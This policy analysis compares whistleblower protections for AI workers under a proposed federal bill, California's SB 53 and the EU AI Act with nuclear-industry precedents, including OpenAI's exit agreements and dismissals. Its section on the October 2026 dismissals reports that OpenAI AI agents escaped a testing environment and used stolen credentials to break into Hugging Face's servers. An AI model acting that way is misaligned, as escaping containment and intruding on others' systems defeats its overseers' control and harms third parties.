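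The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act, in a clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. The EU's AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool and promises a substantive reply within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A researcher in San Francisco could probably use the tool too, but European officials could do little to stop her employer from firing her.

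| | Nuclear (Section 211 and NRC rules) | Federal AI bill | California SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of licensees, contractors and subcontractors | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Employees responsible for the gravest risks | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff |
| What they can report | A suspected breach; no need to show danger | A breach of federal law, a theft risk, or a poor response to a danger | A breach of the act, or a danger of catastrophe | A breach of the AI Act |
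| Internal reports | Protected since 1992 | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Burden of proof | Contributing factor; employer needs clear and convincing evidence | Same | Same | Employer must justify the harm once the employee shows a report and a harm |
| Time to complain | 180 days | 90 days | None stated | Set by each country |
| Access to a court | After one year | After 180 days | Immediate | Through national courts |
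| Silencing agreements | Forbidden | Cannot waive rights | Forbidden | Cannot waive rights |
| Technical regulator | NRC | None created | None created | AI Office |
| Penalty for retaliation | NRC fine | None | None in the act | Set by each country |

Lawmakers have applied one lesson from the nuclear industry by explicitly protecting internal reports. Charles Atchison, who reported problems with welds at the Comanche Peak plant, lost his award because Congress had left such reports out of the 1978 law.

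### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

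OpenAI's agreement resembles the one Joseph Macktal signed at Comanche Peak, though far more money was at stake. Since 1990, the NRC has banned clauses that keep workers from talking to regulators. A similar rule would have forced OpenAI to let its former staff do so, but the company could have complied by adding one sentence to the agreement. Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and none of the NRC's rule, SB 53 or the federal bill protects public warnings.

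Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public warnings when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. They acknowledge that this protection would be new in American law. The case for it is stronger in AI than in the nuclear industry, because nuclear workers have a specialised regulator to turn to.

The federal bill would prevent an agreement from taking away an employee's rights, but it would not forbid a company to write one that appears to do so. An employee who believed such an agreement was valid would stay silent. In John Delcore's case at Millstone, an appeals court held that even offering such terms was illegal, and SB 53 similarly forbids a developer to adopt them.

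### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. By 1 October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

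OpenAI said its own investigation had found that three safety researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI later called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said what the information was.

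The researchers dispute this. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

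If the three worked in California, SB 53 is the most relevant law. As safety researchers, they probably count as covered employees. But the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and METR is none of these. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also reported a serious danger or a breach of the law to their managers. They would then face the same burden of proof as nuclear workers.

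The federal bill would have left the same doubt. It protects reports to someone "working for the employer" whom the employee reasonably believes can investigate the problem. Korbak could argue that this described METR, since OpenAI had asked it to investigate, but a judge might well take that to mean OpenAI's own staff. The three would also have had only until about the end of December to complain.

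Millstone is a better model because employees who spoke to the outside overseers there were helping to carry out an NRC order, whereas METR had only OpenAI's permission. Congress or California could fix this by adding outside evaluators to the list of people employees may safely report to.

Even then, an employer could discipline someone for giving an evaluator information the evaluator did not need, such as customers' private data. Outsiders cannot tell whether anything like that happened here, and they may never find out without an independent investigator who can demand the documents.

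In an earlier case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, Sayidali and colleagues report. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As in the Tennessee Valley Authority's dispute over Beth Wetzel, one person may see a complaint as a report of misconduct while another sees it as evidence of retaliation.

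### Dangers that break no rule

George Galatis could compare what crews did at Millstone with what the plant's licence allowed, so he did not have to prove that the fuel pool would boil. Many AI employees have no similar document to compare their company's conduct with. The 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned the signatories were not yet regulated.

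Suppose a researcher thinks her company has done too little testing of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. No American statute defines how much testing is enough. Under SB 53 she can report a danger instead, but the danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

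Few of the inspectors at Zimmer or Comanche Peak could have met that test. Bad welds were worth reporting because nobody had yet worked out what would happen if they failed. Most concerns the NRC substantiates do not seem to involve serious violations. If a law protects only warnings of catastrophe, employees will be less willing to report smaller problems, including some whose discovery might prevent a catastrophe.

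SB 53 also offers a route closer to the nuclear system. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If the plan promises a particular test and the company skips it, a researcher can report the breach without proving danger, much as Galatis did. But the company writes the plan and can keep it vague. It can also change the plan by publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas Northeast needed the NRC's approval to change its licence.

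The federal bill avoids the catastrophe threshold, but Gitau and colleagues object to its phrase about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic, and claim that the employee had no protection. Their worry seems justified, since Northeast answered Galatis with years of reviews before it improved the cooling system. They slightly overstate the problem, because the employee would only need to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. Congress could still remove the phrase without losing anything useful.

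A better solution is to write the missing rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care. If the bill passed, an employee could report a neglected danger as a breach of federal law. The EU already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

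### Who would examine the concern

Under the federal bill, the Labor Department would rule only on the retaliation claim, so another body would have to examine the AI system and order changes, as the NRC does for reactors.

The bill would let employees report to "the appropriate regulatory official" but would not create one. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general receives employees' reports and an emergency services office receives incident reports. The law gives neither the power to stop a company from using a model. New York is setting up a specialised office with power to write further rules, but its AI law no longer protects employees who might report problems to that office.

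The EU's AI Office comes closest to the NRC. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to order developers to reduce risks. It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). These fines are for breaking the AI Act's rules on models, not for retaliation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

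Because governments have so few specialists, AI companies rely on outside evaluators, whose staff also need protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that an evaluator often works with a developer under an unpaid partnership, so the federal bill would not protect the evaluator's researchers if the developer punished them. Section 211 avoids a similar gap by covering employees of contractors and subcontractors.

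### Shares, mobility and trade secrets

Back pay is a poor measure of what an AI engineer can lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic, another AI developer, receives about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in shares. If half is salary, an engineer kept out of work for a year by retaliation would receive double back pay under the federal bill of $1,114,000 with shares included, but only $557,000, or one year's ordinary pay, without them. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares, so Congress should specify that it does.

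An engineer who found an equally well-paid job within a month would receive only about $46,000 in double back pay. That engineer may not need much help, but the employer would pay very little, and colleagues who saw the dismissal would be no less afraid.

The bill contains no fine to make up the difference. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. The fine that the NRC proposed against the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2020, and later withdrew, was tiny by comparison. The bill does expressly forbid an employer to suspend, threaten, harass or blacklist an employee, which should make it harder for judges to define retaliation as narrowly as they did in that case.

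The ban on blacklisting is important because few companies build the most advanced models. An engineer can easily find other work in software but may have only a handful of employers to choose from in AI safety. Kei Sugaoka faced a similar difficulty as a reactor inspector in Japan. Foreign employees who lose their job may also lose their right to stay in the country, and the bill does not address this.

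Having so few companies also makes it harder to hide who reported a problem. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year. The attorney general may have to withhold figures for small safety teams, as the NRC does for most small workplaces.

Companies have a stronger claim to secrecy in AI than in construction. A document about a model's weaknesses might help a rival copy the model or a criminal misuse it, whereas a photograph of a bad weld was of no use to Brown & Root's competitors. California exempts employees' reports from its public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. These precautions are reasonable, and they let a worker report a problem without making it public.

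### The case against a new federal law

Some employees can already use other laws. California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a suspected violation of law, including workers outside SB 53's narrow definition. Because SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety plan, the general statute covers more AI concerns than it did in 2024. This is a fair argument against rushing new protections, but it depends on California keeping SB 53. A June 2026 House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's text, published by Obernolte's office as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists a section against retaliation on its contents page. If Congress replaces California's rules, employees' protection will depend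 on that section's wording.

Press coverage made OpenAI change its exit agreements, which is another argument that publicity works without a statute. But Kokotajlo could afford to risk a fortune, and reporters were interested in him. Like the General Electric engineers in 1976, he had advantages that most workers lack.

Employers may also fear that protection would encourage leaks. The federal bill gives little reason for this fear, because it protects only lawful acts and reports made inside the company or to the government. The advocates' proposal to protect some public warnings would be riskier, and any such rule should not protect disclosing details that could help someone steal or misuse a model.

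Opportunistic claims are a more serious concern. An employee who expects to lose a job has a reason to report something first. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, which would strengthen that incentive. The nuclear record is fairly reassuring, because courts have rejected such claims and few nuclear workers now file any.

The federal bill could produce many more cases, because it would cover almost any employer, not only AI developers. It would also cover any breach of federal law related to the use of AI. A shop assistant who reported that scheduling software had caused staff to lose overtime pay could bring a claim. Such workers may deserve protection, but their cases would go to the same investigators and judges as those of employees who warn about dangerous models. Congress could reduce the risk of another backlog like the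 one in the early 1990s by limiting the bill to AI developers and their contractors and evaluators, or by giving the department enough staff for the wider law.
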